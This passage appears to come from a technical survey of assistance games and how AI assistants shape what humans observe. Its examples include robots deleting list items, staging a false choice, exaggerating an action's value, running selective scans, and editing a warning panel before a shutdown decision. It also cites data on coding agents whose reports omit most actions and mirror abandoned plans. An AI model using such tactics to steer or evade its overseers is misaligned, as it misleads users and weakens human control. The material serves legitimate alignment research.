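Designers already build systems that withhold information to improve people's decisions. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes an approach in which the human always makes the decision and a learned policy chooses what she sees. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Noti and Chen on predicting risk before trial, in which a system showed people an algorithm's score only when it predicted the score would be more accurate than their own first estimate. People predicted better than when they always saw the score. The motive is the same as the robot's in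 the last game. Whether people benefit depends on how well the system predicts their mistakes.

### People who are told that a machine has deferred

Experiments suggest that real people infer something from a machine's decision to defer. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. An AI system had deferred on all 80 photographs, though the participants didn't know this. Each photograph came with the system's prediction, a note that it had deferred, both, or neither. People judged significantly more accurately when they saw the deferral note without the prediction. The researchers assigned photographs to the four conditions at random, so the improvement came from how people responded to the note.

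A similar message made clinicians err in a particular direction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of hospital patients who were short of breath and asked them whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One group saw all of a model's predictions. For the other group, the system hid the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and showed the words "the model defers to you" instead.

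For diagnoses where the model's predictions were likely to mislead, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 per cent of the time without the model and 50 per cent when they saw its predictions. Hiding those predictions reversed part of this drop. But clinicians who saw the deferral message withheld needed treatment more often than they did without the model, especially if they had never used AI in their practice.

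Before they began, all the clinicians in that group had confirmed that a deferral meant the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Their decisions still shifted towards not treating, as if a deferral were evidence that nothing was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues warn that this may be the more harmful direction for such patients. In the file deletion game, by contrast, the human knows exactly which cases lead the robot to wait, so her inference from its waiting is correct.

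## Hiding software versions from a human who chooses well

The robot in the file deletion game can't change what the human sees, but many real assistants can, because they run commands, search the web and write the summaries people read. Emmons and colleagues study robots that can do this in partially observable assistance games, where each player again sees only part of the world. They ask whether a robot that shares the human's payoff would ever give her less information than it could, even if she always makes the best choice her information allows.

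### What counts as interference

Suppose one thermometer shows the exact temperature and another shows only "warm" or "cold". Anyone with the exact reading can work out what the cruder thermometer shows, but nobody can go the other way. Emmons and colleagues therefore call one signal at most as informative as another if somebody could produce it by adding noise to the other. Rounding, deleting and random scrambling all count as noise. Formally, let $P(\cdot \mid s)$ be the distribution of one signal when the world is in state $s$, and $\hat{P}(\cdot \mid s)$ the distribution of the other. Then $\hat{P}$ is at most as informative as $P$ if there is a rule $F$, possibly random, such that for every state $s$

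$$X \sim P(\cdot \mid s) \;\Rightarrow\; F(X) \sim \hat{P}(\cdot \mid s).$$

The same $F$ has to work in every state, so a person can apply it without knowing which state she is in. Many pairs of signals can't be compared this way. For example, nobody can produce a humidity reading by adding noise to a temperature reading, or the reverse.

An action is observation-interfering if another action available to the robot, with the same effects on the world and the same immediate payoff, would have given the human a strictly more informative signal. A robot that skips a status report to put out a fire isn't interfering, because sending the report would have meant letting the fire burn, which is a different effect on the world.

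The definition handles some cases poorly, and Emmons and colleagues list these in an appendix. For instance, if the human already knows which version of Linux a machine runs, hiding that information from her still counts as interference. They consider these cases minor because none of their results depends on them.

### Turning the log back on

In one example, a robot has to install CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips, on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The robot can turn logging on first so that the human sees a message reporting success or failure. Otherwise, she sees nothing. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Not running it is worth 0.

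Without a message, the human expects 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 from the experiment, so she doesn't run it and the payoff is 0. With the message, she runs it only if the installation succeeded, and the expected payoff is 0.5. The robot therefore turns logging on, even though half the time this reveals that its installation failed. Leaving logging off would be interference, because anyone could produce the same blank screen by deleting the message.

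Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Lang and colleagues on systems trained from human ratings. Such training can give a system an incentive to hide error messages, because hiding them leads to better ratings. The robot in the logging example gains only from the experiment going well, not from her approval, and the experiment can't go well unless she knows about the error.

The example illustrates a general result, Theorem 4.2. If the robot has no private information, meaning that the human's observations always determine the robot's, then some optimal policy pair is free of interference.

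1. Take any optimal pair in which the robot sometimes interferes.
2. Replace each interfering action with the more informative alternative. By definition, this changes neither the world nor the immediate payoff.
3. The human now gets a richer signal. She adds the noise herself, by applying $F$, and then acts exactly as she did before. She knows when to do this because she knows everything the robot has seen, and so can work out where it would have interfered.
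4. Her actions have not changed, so the payoff hasn't either, and the new pair is also optimal.

Blurring the signal this way is only a means of showing that the human can't lose by receiving more information, not something anyone would want to do. In the logging example, a human who ignores the message still gets 0, while one who uses it gets 0.5.

### A shortened package list

The third step of that proof fails if the robot knows something the human doesn't. Suppose she asks the robot which versions of CUDA she could install. Each of the ten versions may or may not be available, and may or may not be compatible with her other software. All combinations in which at least one version is both available and compatible are equally likely. A list shows the available versions, but only the robot knows which ones are compatible. It can't send her a message, but it can delete any versions from the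 list before she sees it. She then picks one version, and the payoff is 1 if that version is both available and compatible and 0 otherwise.

If the robot deletes nothing, the human can only pick a listed version at random, and she succeeds about 53 per cent of the time. If it deletes the incompatible versions, every version left works, so she always succeeds.

Each deletion is interference, because anyone with the full list could delete the same version. Deleting nothing is the robot's only non-interfering action, and a robot that always does this averages 0.53. Every optimal pair in this game therefore includes interference, even though the human is rational and the robot wants exactly what she does.

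Unlike the game with two private numbers in the previous section, the plan doesn't need a prearranged code. The human can treat the list as if nobody had touched it. Emmons and colleagues call this observing naively, which they define as playing a best response to some robot that never takes an interfering action. If a thermometer shows 37 degrees, a human who observes naively assumes the temperature is 37 degrees, without wondering whether the robot set the display to 37 to tell her something else.

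The result does not contradict the classic theorem of decision theory that more information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average, because that theorem covers people deciding alone. *Positive value of information in games*, by Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, identifies a class of games in which more information benefits every player. Emmons and colleagues point out that this class includes games with a shared payoff. But the players in those games all move once and at the same time, so nobody can learn from anyone else's move. In the package game, the human moves second and can learn what the robot knows only from the list. She learns more about availability from an untouched list, but nothing about compatibility, which is what she needs to know.

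The incentive should therefore disappear once the robot can tell the human what it knows, and Theorem 4.5 confirms this. The theorem adds a free channel, like the one in the file deletion game, through which the robot can report everything it has observed. There is then always an optimal pair in which the robot takes no interfering actions and the human observes naively. In their proof, Emmons and colleagues have the robot report everything it sees and stop interfering. The human can then work out what the robot would otherwise have shown her, so the rest of the argument for Theorem 4.2 still applies. In the package game there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible patterns of compatibility, so 1,024 messages are enough. The human gets the full list and the robot's report, rules out the incompatible versions herself, and succeeds every time.

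### What she learns if she knows the rule

A smaller case has three versions, A, B and C. A and B are available, and B and C are compatible. The robot deletes A from the list, so the human sees only B and installs it.

If she took the list at face value, she now also believes that A is unavailable, which is false. If she knows that the robot deletes incompatible versions, she infers instead that B works and that A is either available but incompatible, compatible but unavailable, or neither available nor compatible. These three possibilities are equally likely, so she gives a probability of one third to A being available. The full list would have shown her whether A is available, but one third is the right probability given what she has seen.

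This is why Emmons and colleagues distinguish between interference by a single action and interference by a whole policy. At the action level, they compare "delete A" with "delete nothing" as if the robot would do the same thing whatever it knew, so deleting A only removes information. At the policy level, they compare complete rules and assume that the human knows which rule the robot follows. Under the rule "delete whatever is incompatible", she learns about compatibility, which the untouched list doesn't show, but loses some information about availability. Neither list can be turned into the other by adding noise, so the robot's policy interferes at the action level but not at the policy level.

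Theorem 4.7 generalises this by showing that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair with no interference at the policy level. The proof again replaces the robot's policy with a more informative one and lets the human add the noise herself. But a robot that can randomise has infinitely many policies, so there might always be a still more informative replacement. Emmons and colleagues avoid this by choosing, at each step, the optimal policy that leaves the human least uncertain about the state of the world, as measured by entropy, and they show that such a policy exists. No policy with the same effects can be more informative than the chosen one, because it would also be optimal, since she could add the noise herself, and would leave her even less uncertain, contradicting the choice.

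A policy that passes this test can still replace everything the human sees. Emmons and colleagues imagine a sensor that shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. A robot with better evidence about the temperature could overwrite every reading with a number that encodes what it knows. Each overwrite is interference at the action level, because a number fixed in advance carries no information about the weather. But a human who knows the robot's policy learns more from the overwritten display than she would from the sensor.

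Knowing the policy also keeps her beliefs calibrated, so that things she considers 30 per cent likely happen about 30 per cent of the time. She can treat the robot as part of her environment, like a sensor with a known fault, and apply the ordinary rules of probability. If the robot changes its policy from one game to the next, she also needs to know how it does so. If she is unsure of the policy, calibrated probabilities over the possible policies are enough. Interference then leaves her less certain than she could have been, but not systematically wrong. Emmons and colleagues therefore call it interference rather than deception.

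That word suits a human who knows the rule more than it suits one who doesn't. The human who took the three-version list at face value was wrong about A. Her mistake didn't affect the payoff, because the game ended when she installed B. If she had been willing to upgrade her other software to use A, the shortened list would have misled her about something she cared about.

### A false choice between computers

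The robot can also interfere to learn something from the human. Suppose she is choosing between two nodes (individual computers in a cluster) to run a job. Some nodes are built for graphics chips (GPUs) and others for ordinary processors (CPUs), which come from either AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about whether she gets a GPU or a CPU node, and a little about the brand.

Today both nodes are CPU nodes, one of each brand. The human's preferred brand is worth 1 to her and the other 0. Later, the robot must choose between a GPU node and a CPU node on her behalf. That choice is worth 10 if it picks the kind she prefers and 0 if it doesn't. The robot doesn't know her preferences, but it can make one of today's nodes look like a GPU node.

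If the robot shows her the real nodes, she picks her preferred brand, and the robot doesn't learn whether she prefers GPU or CPU nodes. If it thinks both are equally likely, its later choice is worth 5. If it shows her a false choice between a GPU and a CPU node, her answer reveals which kind she prefers, and the later choice is worth 10. But she gets her preferred brand today only by luck. With even odds, the options compare as follows.

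| Today, with two CPU nodes | Today's job | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot shows the real nodes | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Robot shows a false choice | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Human signals her preference through a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Human tells the robot her preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The false choice loses 0.5 today, so it is worthwhile whenever the robot is less than 95 per cent sure which kind she prefers. If the robot had ten later choices to make instead of one, and no other chance to learn, the threshold would be 99.5 per cent.

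The robot has no private information here, so by Theorem 4.2 there must be an optimal pair without interference, but it requires the code in the third row of the table. The human picks the first node if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, regardless of which brand she likes. Emmons and colleagues find this implausible, because the two players would have to agree on the code in advance and half the time she would have to pass over the node she wants. They describe a human as acting naively if she takes the option with the highest immediate payoff whenever her choice doesn't affect the state of the world. In every optimal pair for this game, either the human doesn't act naively or the robot interferes at both levels. Letting the robot send her messages doesn't help, because she has the information that the robot lacks.

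Letting her send messages to the robot does help. By Theorem 5.3, if messages flow freely in both directions, some optimal pair has a naive human and no interference at either level, because players who can report everything they know don't need to use actions as messages. In the node example, she might tell the robot that she prefers GPUs and then pick the brand she likes. The total is then 11, so asking her is better than the false choice as long as the question lowers the total by less than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues think a robot might still avoid asking, because it may have many decisions to make and asking about each one would be tiresome.

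The false choice can work even on a human who knows the robot uses it. If the robot puts the false label on either node at random, picking the kind she prefers is right when the GPU node is real and no worse than the alternative when it isn't. But a human who doesn't know will believe the false display and think her job is running on a GPU. Most people would call that a lie, and a robot that did this to its programmers would violate the condition against deception that Soares and colleagues set for corrigibility.

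### How easily the conditions fail

If communication takes no effort, the robot in the package game does equally well by deleting versions or by reporting which ones are compatible, and each option is worth 1. If reading the report takes the human any effort, deleting is strictly better. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to matter in practice even when the robot can send text messages, because communication takes time and effort and people and machines will sometimes misunderstand each other.

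Reporting everything also doesn't ensure that she takes it in. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Participants missed small but important errors when the display listed the agent's steps at length. A new display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy.

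The argument about calibration depends on the human knowing the robot's policy, and users of current systems often don't. The report a coding agent writes for the developer after finishing a task is in effect a shortened list of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,851 real sessions. The reports referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. These figures were much the same whether or not the developer later had to correct the work, so a thin report did not indicate that the work needed correcting. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

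Much of what these reports omit is probably routine, such as opening files, and a developer may be glad not to read about it. But she doesn't know the agent's rule for what to omit. If a report doesn't mention a failed test, she can't tell whether all the tests passed, the agent ran none, or it left the failure out.

Even people who know the rule that determines what they are shown often fail to use it. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them the numbers that agreed with their guess, adding others only if needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

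In one round, participants who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, so each was 70 on average, and the best estimate was 110. Averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The mean answer was 119. In a control group, the computer displayed a 70 in place of each hidden low number, which conveyed the same information, and the mean answer was 110. Across the experiment, many people either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't help, but a reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see roughly halved the error.

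The naive human realistically describes many people. Their naivety is harmless in the package game, where someone who takes the list at face value still picks a version that works, but it does harm wherever the right choice depends on noticing what is missing.

Theorems 4.2, 4.5, 4.7 and 5.3 are also limited because they guarantee only that some optimal pair is free of interference, and others may not be. In the package game with a free channel, one optimal robot reports everything and another deletes versions without saying so, and there is no payoff reason to prefer the open one. Emmons and colleagues add that an optimal pair is probably easier to compute if both players share all their information, which they see as a reason to give the players a way to share it.

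Two players might be able to learn a good pair of policies that they couldn't compute. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient algorithms with which a human and an assistant learn near-optimal joint policies over repeated interactions. The human changes her policy only rarely, so that the assistant can keep up. But in that model only the human has private information, and the assistant only responds to what she does. The algorithms therefore don't cover a robot that knows about compatibility and can edit her list.

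### From package lists to a shutdown switch

Emmons's doctoral dissertation, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, treats observation interference and the off-switch problem within one framework. An example with invented numbers shows how the two can combine. In it, a panel of warnings replaces the list of packages, and instead of choosing a version, the human decides whether to let the robot carry on or switch it off.

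As in the running example, the robot proposes a job that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. A warning appears on the panel whenever the job is bad. A false alarm also appears in a third of the cases where the job is good. The robot can tell false alarms from real ones, but the human can't. The robot can't send her a message, but it can remove a warning from the panel.

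If the robot leaves the panel alone, two out of three warnings are real, so she switches the robot off whenever she sees one. The payoff is 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the robot removes the false alarms, she stops every bad job and allows every good one, which raises the payoff to 6. Shutdowns fall from 60 in every 100 jobs to 40, and she would have regretted all 20 that the robot prevented.

This robot's moves in the off-switch game are perfectly deferential. It always proposes the job, waits for her answer and obeys. It could also get 6 by starting the job without asking whenever it recognised a false alarm. Either way, the robot itself decides what to do about false alarms, but when it does this by editing the panel, an observer can't tell from what happens at the switch.

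If the robot could label each warning as real or false, the payoff would be 6 with nothing hidden. Labeling must not reduce the payoff, and the human must understand the labels. A channel that can't carry everything the robot knows may not be enough, since Garber and colleagues found that limited communication can make a robot defer less.

The benefit also depends on the robot's judgement. Suppose it mistakes a fraction *m* of the real warnings for false alarms, and she trusts the panel. Editing the panel then yields 6 − 4*m*, which is still better than leaving it alone if *m* is below one half. If a bad job actually loses 100, an unedited panel still yields 4, because she stops every job with a warning. An edited one yields 6 − 40*m*, which is worse than 4 once *m* exceeds 5 per cent. A robot that misjudges 20 per cent of real warnings, and wrongly believes that a bad job loses only 10,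 expects 5.2 from editing the panel when the true figure is −2.

She would have trouble discovering this before a bad job did damage, because the robot has hidden the warnings she would need to see. Emmons and colleagues suggest that designers could make systems disclose any interference and let users override it. Here the panel could show how many warnings the robot has hidden and let her open them. With the robot that misjudges 20 per cent of real warnings, about 29 per cent of the hidden ones would be real. If she investigated ten of them, she would have about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one real warning.

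## Steering a human who makes mistakes

The human who reads a shortened package list chooses as well as her information allows, but real people sometimes choose badly even when they have all the information they need. A robot that expects this has a reason to influence them even if it has no information they lack. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The toddler could hardly understand a fault in the car's driving or respond to it sensibly, so the researchers think it would be irresponsible to give her an off switch.

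### When a press stops tracking value

Their model of a fallible adult is the noisily rational human, who errs more often the less the error costs her. She allows an action worth $U_a$ with probability

$$\pi(U_a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta U_a}}.$$

The number β measures her reliability. At β = 0 she flips a coin, and as β grows she approaches the rational human. With β = 1, she chooses wrongly 27 per cent of the time when 1 unit is at stake, 2 per cent of the time when 4 units are, and 0.1 per cent of the time when 7 are. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write $U_a/\beta$ in the formula, so in their paper a high β means more errors.)

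Their Theorem 2 gives the robot's incentive to wait for any such response rule. It assumes that the robot's belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The robot's best guess is then to act if μ is positive and to switch off if it is negative. Let *C* be the event that the human overrules this guess, and let π′ be the slope of her response, meaning how fast her probability of approval rises as the action gets better. Then

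$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

The proof uses an identity for a normally distributed quantity $X$, $\mathbb{E}[X f(X)] = \mu\,\mathbb{E}[f(X)] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[f'(X)]$. Substituting π for $f$ gives the value of waiting, $\mu\,\mathbb{E}[\pi] + \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi']$. If μ is positive, the alternative is acting at once, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ from the value of waiting leaves $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - \mu(1 - \mathbb{E}[\pi])$, where $1 - \mathbb{E}[\pi]$ is the probability that the human stops the robot. If μ is negative, the alternative is switching off, which is worth 0, and the same steps give the same formula.

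The term $|\mu|\Pr(C)$ is what the robot would lose if the human's corrections were random, and the other term is what it gains because they aren't random. For a robot whose belief has mean 2 and standard deviation 10, the terms are as follows.

| Human | $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi']$ | $\lvert\mu\rvert\Pr(C)$ | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3.91 | 0.84 | 3.07 |
| Noisily rational, β = 0.1 | 2.05 | 0.92 | 1.14 |
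| Flips a coin | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

All three humans stop the robot about equally often, between 42 and 50 per cent of the time, but they differ in whether they are more likely to do so when its action is worse. If the average slope of that relationship is zero or negative, nothing offsets the loss from the human's corrections, and waiting cannot be the robot's only best move. Greater certainty can also remove the robot's reason to wait. When the standard deviation of its belief is 1 instead of 10, Δ for the human with β = 0.1 falls from 1.14 to −0.88, although she is as reliable as before.

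### When exaggeration pays

Theorem 2 treats the human's response as fixed. Suppose instead that the robot can change that response by making the action look better than it is, and that she doesn't discount what it tells her. In the running example, with values of +10 and −10, a human with β = 0.1 errs 27 per cent of the time. Exaggeration makes her approve both good and bad actions more often. The table compares exaggeration with acting at once and with helping her choose more carefully, which here means doubling β.

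| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acts at once | Asks honestly | Asks, with the best exaggeration | Asks honestly after doubling β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 4.81 |
| 80% | 6 | 5.31 | 6.16 | 6.81 |
| 90% | 8 | 6.31 | 8 | 7.81 |

At 60 per cent, the best exaggeration makes the action look 4.4 units better than it is and gains the robot very little. At 80 per cent, an honest robot would bypass her, but a robot that can exaggerate overstates the value by 18 units and then asks her, so it looks more deferential than the honest one. At 90 per cent, more exaggeration always raises the payoff, which approaches the 8 units that the robot would get by acting at once.

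The robot does better by helping the human choose carefully than by exaggerating a benefit, unless it is very sure of its own judgment. But exaggerating is easy, and the robot may find it hard to give such help.

### A manual or a summary

The robot can also gain by telling the human less, without saying anything false. In an example by Emmons and colleagues, a human must choose between two flags (options) for a terminal command. One flag is worth 0, the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, and she doesn't know which is which. The robot can show her the manual, which gives both values exactly, or a short summary, which says only which flag is better. Neither player has private information. Choosing the summary counts as observation interference, because anyone with the manual could write the summary.

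A rational human would average 4 with either document. The noisily rational human with β = 1 does better with the summary:

- With the manual, she knows whether 1 or 7 is at stake. She picks the right flag 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 99.9 per cent in the second, so she averages ½ × 0.731 × 1 + ½ × 0.999 × 7 ≈ 3.86.
- With the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4. She picks it 98.2 per cent of the time, so she averages 0.982 × 4 ≈ 3.93.

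Emmons and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the calculation doesn't depend on the document's length. The whole gain arises because the human is careless when she knows that little is at stake, and the summary keeps her from finding that out.

The result reverses for a human who makes more mistakes. With β = 0.3, she averages 3.41 with the manual and 3.07 with the summary, because she needs to know that 7 is at stake before she chooses with any care. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in any single decision, more information never hurts her if β is small enough. But withholding information helps when it shows only how much better the best option is and β is large enough.

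In the flag game, the summary and the manual do equally well when β is about 0.77. Above that value the summary does better by at most 0.09, but below it the summary can do worse by as much as 0.34. A robot that is unsure how reliable the human is should therefore lean towards the manual.

### Hiding products from the shopper

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a robot whose interference takes away information that only the human has. The human chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two random scores between 0 and 1. She sees one score for each product. The robot sees the other score for some of them and can't report it, but it can hide products from her, and she never picks a hidden one. She chooses noisily among the rest, using only the scores she sees. If the robot has to hide a given number of products, its best plan is to hide those with the lowest scores of the kind she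 can't see, counting any score it can't see either as 0.5.

The simulation ran 30,000 trials for each setting, with β ranging from 0.01 to 100 and a robot that saw two scores. At β = 0.01, the robot did best by hiding four products, which left the human no choice, even though it knew less about the products than she did. At higher values, the robot had to weigh what it could convey by hiding a product against what she lost by not seeing it. The expected payoffs at the two extremes follow from simple averages.

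| Products hidden | Human picks at random | Human always picks the highest score she sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

When the human is reliable, hiding one product helps slightly, while hiding four reduces the value she gets by about 9 per cent compared with the full list.

A second set of runs varied how many scores the robot saw, from none to five. When it saw none, each hidden product lowered the payoff. The more it saw, the more it gained by hiding. With all five scores, the best it could do for a reliable human was to hide two or three products, which gave an average payoff of 1.42. If it could tell her the scores and she added them to her own, she would average about 1.48.

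### Persuasion with true evidence

Economists have a standard model of influence through information alone. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, ask whether a sender can gain by choosing what evidence a rational receiver sees, when the receiver knows how the sender chose it. The sender commits to an investigation in advance and must report the result honestly. Tadepalli, in *Bayesian persuasion*, brought the model into the discussion of persuasive AI.

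In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially think the probability of guilt is 0.3. Without evidence, the judge always acquits. If an investigation settled the question, she would convict 30 per cent of defendants.

The prosecutor does better with a less thorough investigation, one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. It incriminates 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 per cent of all defendants. Half of those are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts them all, even though she knows that 70 per cent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

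The judge reaches the right verdict 70 per cent of the time, the same as with no evidence, so she is no worse off. But full evidence would have made her right every time. Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason.

Their general result explains why the robot in the original off-switch game has no use for such evidence. If the sender's payoff, plotted against the receiver's belief, bends upwards everywhere (is convex), full disclosure is best. If it bends downwards everywhere, silence is best. Suppose a rational human thinks an action is good with probability *p*, with values of +10 and −10 as before. Approving is worth 20*p* − 10 to her and refusing is worth 0, so she chooses whichever is larger. If the robot shares her payoff, its curve is flat up to one half and then rises, which makes it convex. At an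 initial belief of 0.3, full evidence is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, while the prosecutor's kind of evidence is worth 0 because it leads her to approve as many bad actions as good ones.

The robot therefore has no incentive to select evidence when it shares the human's payoff and she is rational. That incentive can return if she makes mistakes or if the robot is wrong about her payoff. With a noisily rational human, the curve bends upwards when β times the difference between her options is below about 2.4, and downwards when it is above. In the flag game with β = 1, the summary leaves her with a difference of 4, where the curve bends downwards and vagueness helps. With β = 0.3, even the largest difference, 7, gives a product of only 2.1, so she does better with the manual.

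### A robot that is wrongly sure

Now suppose the robot is mistaken about what she values. It proposes to clear some old folders from her computer, and its designers have made sure it can't do so without her approval. There is a 70 per cent chance that the folders contain drafts she wants to keep. Clearing them is worth +10 to her if there are no drafts and −10 if there are. The robot thinks she doesn't care about drafts, so it puts the value at +10 in both cases. It can choose how thoroughly to scan the folders before it asks, and it reports the result truthfully.

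| Scan | She approves | Payoff the robot expects | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Complete | 30% | 3 | 3 |
| Finds drafts in four sevenths of the cases where they exist | 60% | 6 | 0 |
| Never finds drafts, but she thinks it is complete | 100% | 10 | −4 |

The robot is now in the prosecutor's position, though it is trying to maximise the human's payoff. If she knows how the scans work, the robot picks the partial scan. She then approves twice as often as she would after a complete scan, and in half of those cases she loses drafts. If she doesn't know how they work, the robot picks the scan that never finds anything.

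Carey studied a related failure in a robot with a one in ten chance of a sign error in its reward function. Making the robot obey every shutdown order restored a positive expected value, as long as the robot had to pass through a state in which the human could give the order. When the robot could bypass that state, the version with the sign error did. An obedient robot could also avoid shutdown by persuading the human not to order it.

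Being wrong about the facts has a different effect. Suppose the robot knows that drafts matter to her but is 95 per cent sure there are none. It expects 9.5 from a complete scan and about 9.3 from the partial one, so it chooses the complete scan, which will reveal its mistake. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove a general form of this. Roughly, when two people start with different beliefs, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, give conditions under which, for almost every pair of differing beliefs, a sender gains from providing evidence, even if it would gain nothing when the two agreed. The gain is relative to providing no evidence, and in this example an honest scan is enough to achieve it.

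A robot can be wrong about the human's values without having reason to show her selective evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a lobbyist who funds a study for a politician, who then adopts whatever policy the evidence suggests is best. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the truly best policy and a fixed one that industry favours. If the truly best policy has more than half the weight, the lobbyist does best by revealing everything, however extreme the industry's favourite is. If it has less than half, he reveals nothing. By analogy, a robot with a constant bias may still disclose everything if its estimate of the human's goal depends mostly on the right things.

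The folder robot's cruder error also makes persuasion easier, because a robot that values a yes equally in every case needs to know little about how rational the human is to persuade her well. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2022) studies senders who always want a yes from a noisily rational receiver. If a yes is worth the same to the sender whatever the facts are, the sender does best by revealing less to a more rational receiver. A sender who has no idea how rational the receiver is can still get at least half of the best possible result by using a suitable scheme designed for a fully rational receiver. If the value of a yes depends on the facts, no single scheme guarantees any fixed share of the best result across all levels of rationality.

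### Help and manipulation

When a robot expects the human to make mistakes, there is a good case for correcting her false beliefs, for simplifying what she sees, and for making the shutdown decision for her.

Suppose a human refuses to let the robot clear some folders because she thinks they hold drafts, when they hold only duplicates. She would presumably want the robot to tell her, and she can check. But the robot may not know whether she has made a mistake. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that an action is good, a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, and she errs 27 per cent of the time. If she refuses, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the action is good at 0.77, so the robot expects to gain 5.4 by changing her mind. If such actions are in fact good only half the time, the probability after her refusal is 0.27, and changing her mind loses 4.6 on average.

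When the robot simplifies what it tells the human, she still makes the decision, and many people would rather read a summary than a manual. But she may be careless about small stakes because she saves her attention for larger ones. In that case, a robot that hides the stakes makes her put effort into a choice she would have been content to get wrong occasionally. The payoffs in the flag game don't include that effort.

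Making the choice for the toddler in the car is plainly right. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) examines when to leave a decision to an adult with knowledge of their own. A designer can act on an algorithm's prediction or pass the case to a person with private information and a known bias, such as a social worker who investigates too few reports of child maltreatment because investigating takes effort. Passing the case on is strictly better only if the worker's information could change the decision and the designer, seeing the same information, would decide as the worker does. Xu also finds that insisting on a human in the loop, or on the most accurate possible prediction, can make some decisions worse. These results assume that the designer knows the worker's bias, whereas a robot has to estimate a human's bias and may mistake a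 preference it hasn't understood for one.

Theorem 2 shows why the robot may be unable to tell help from manipulation. Useful information makes the human's answers track value more closely, which raises $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi']$. Pressure towards the robot's best guess lowers $|\mu|\Pr(C)$, which is subtracted from that term. As the robot becomes certain, $\sigma^2$ goes to zero and only $-|\mu|\Pr(C)$ remains, so anything that makes her less likely to overrule the robot counts as an improvement. Wängberg and colleagues represent an erring human as a player who sometimes has the robot's payoffs and sometimes their exact opposite. Her mistaken refusal is then an opponent's move, and the robot has as much reason to outmanoeuvre her as to inform her.

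Someone who knows the true values in a set of test cases can tell exaggeration from an improvement in the human's reliability by checking how often she approves good and bad actions. In the exaggeration example, the robot that is 80 per cent sure raises her approval of good actions from 73 to 94 per cent, and of bad ones from 27 to 69 per cent. Doubling her reliability instead raises approval of good actions to 88 per cent and lowers approval of bad ones to 12 per cent. The robot can't run this test on its own proposals, because it would already need to know which of them are bad.

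## Robot movements that reveal or disguise a goal

In the cases so far, the human learns about a proposed action from a request, a list or a report. She can also watch the robot act and stop it partway. What she learns then depends on how the robot moves, and a robot that can predict how she will interpret its movements can choose them to influence her.

### Expected motion and revealing motion

*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion, which people often confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly and confidently infer it from the motion.

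Their formulas assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently. Let $C[\xi]$ be the cost that an observer attaches to a path $\xi$, such as its length. She considers a path likely in proportion to $\exp(-C[\xi])$, which is also its predictability score. When she has seen only the first part of a path, from the start $S$ to the current position $Q$, her probability that the robot is heading for goal $G$ is

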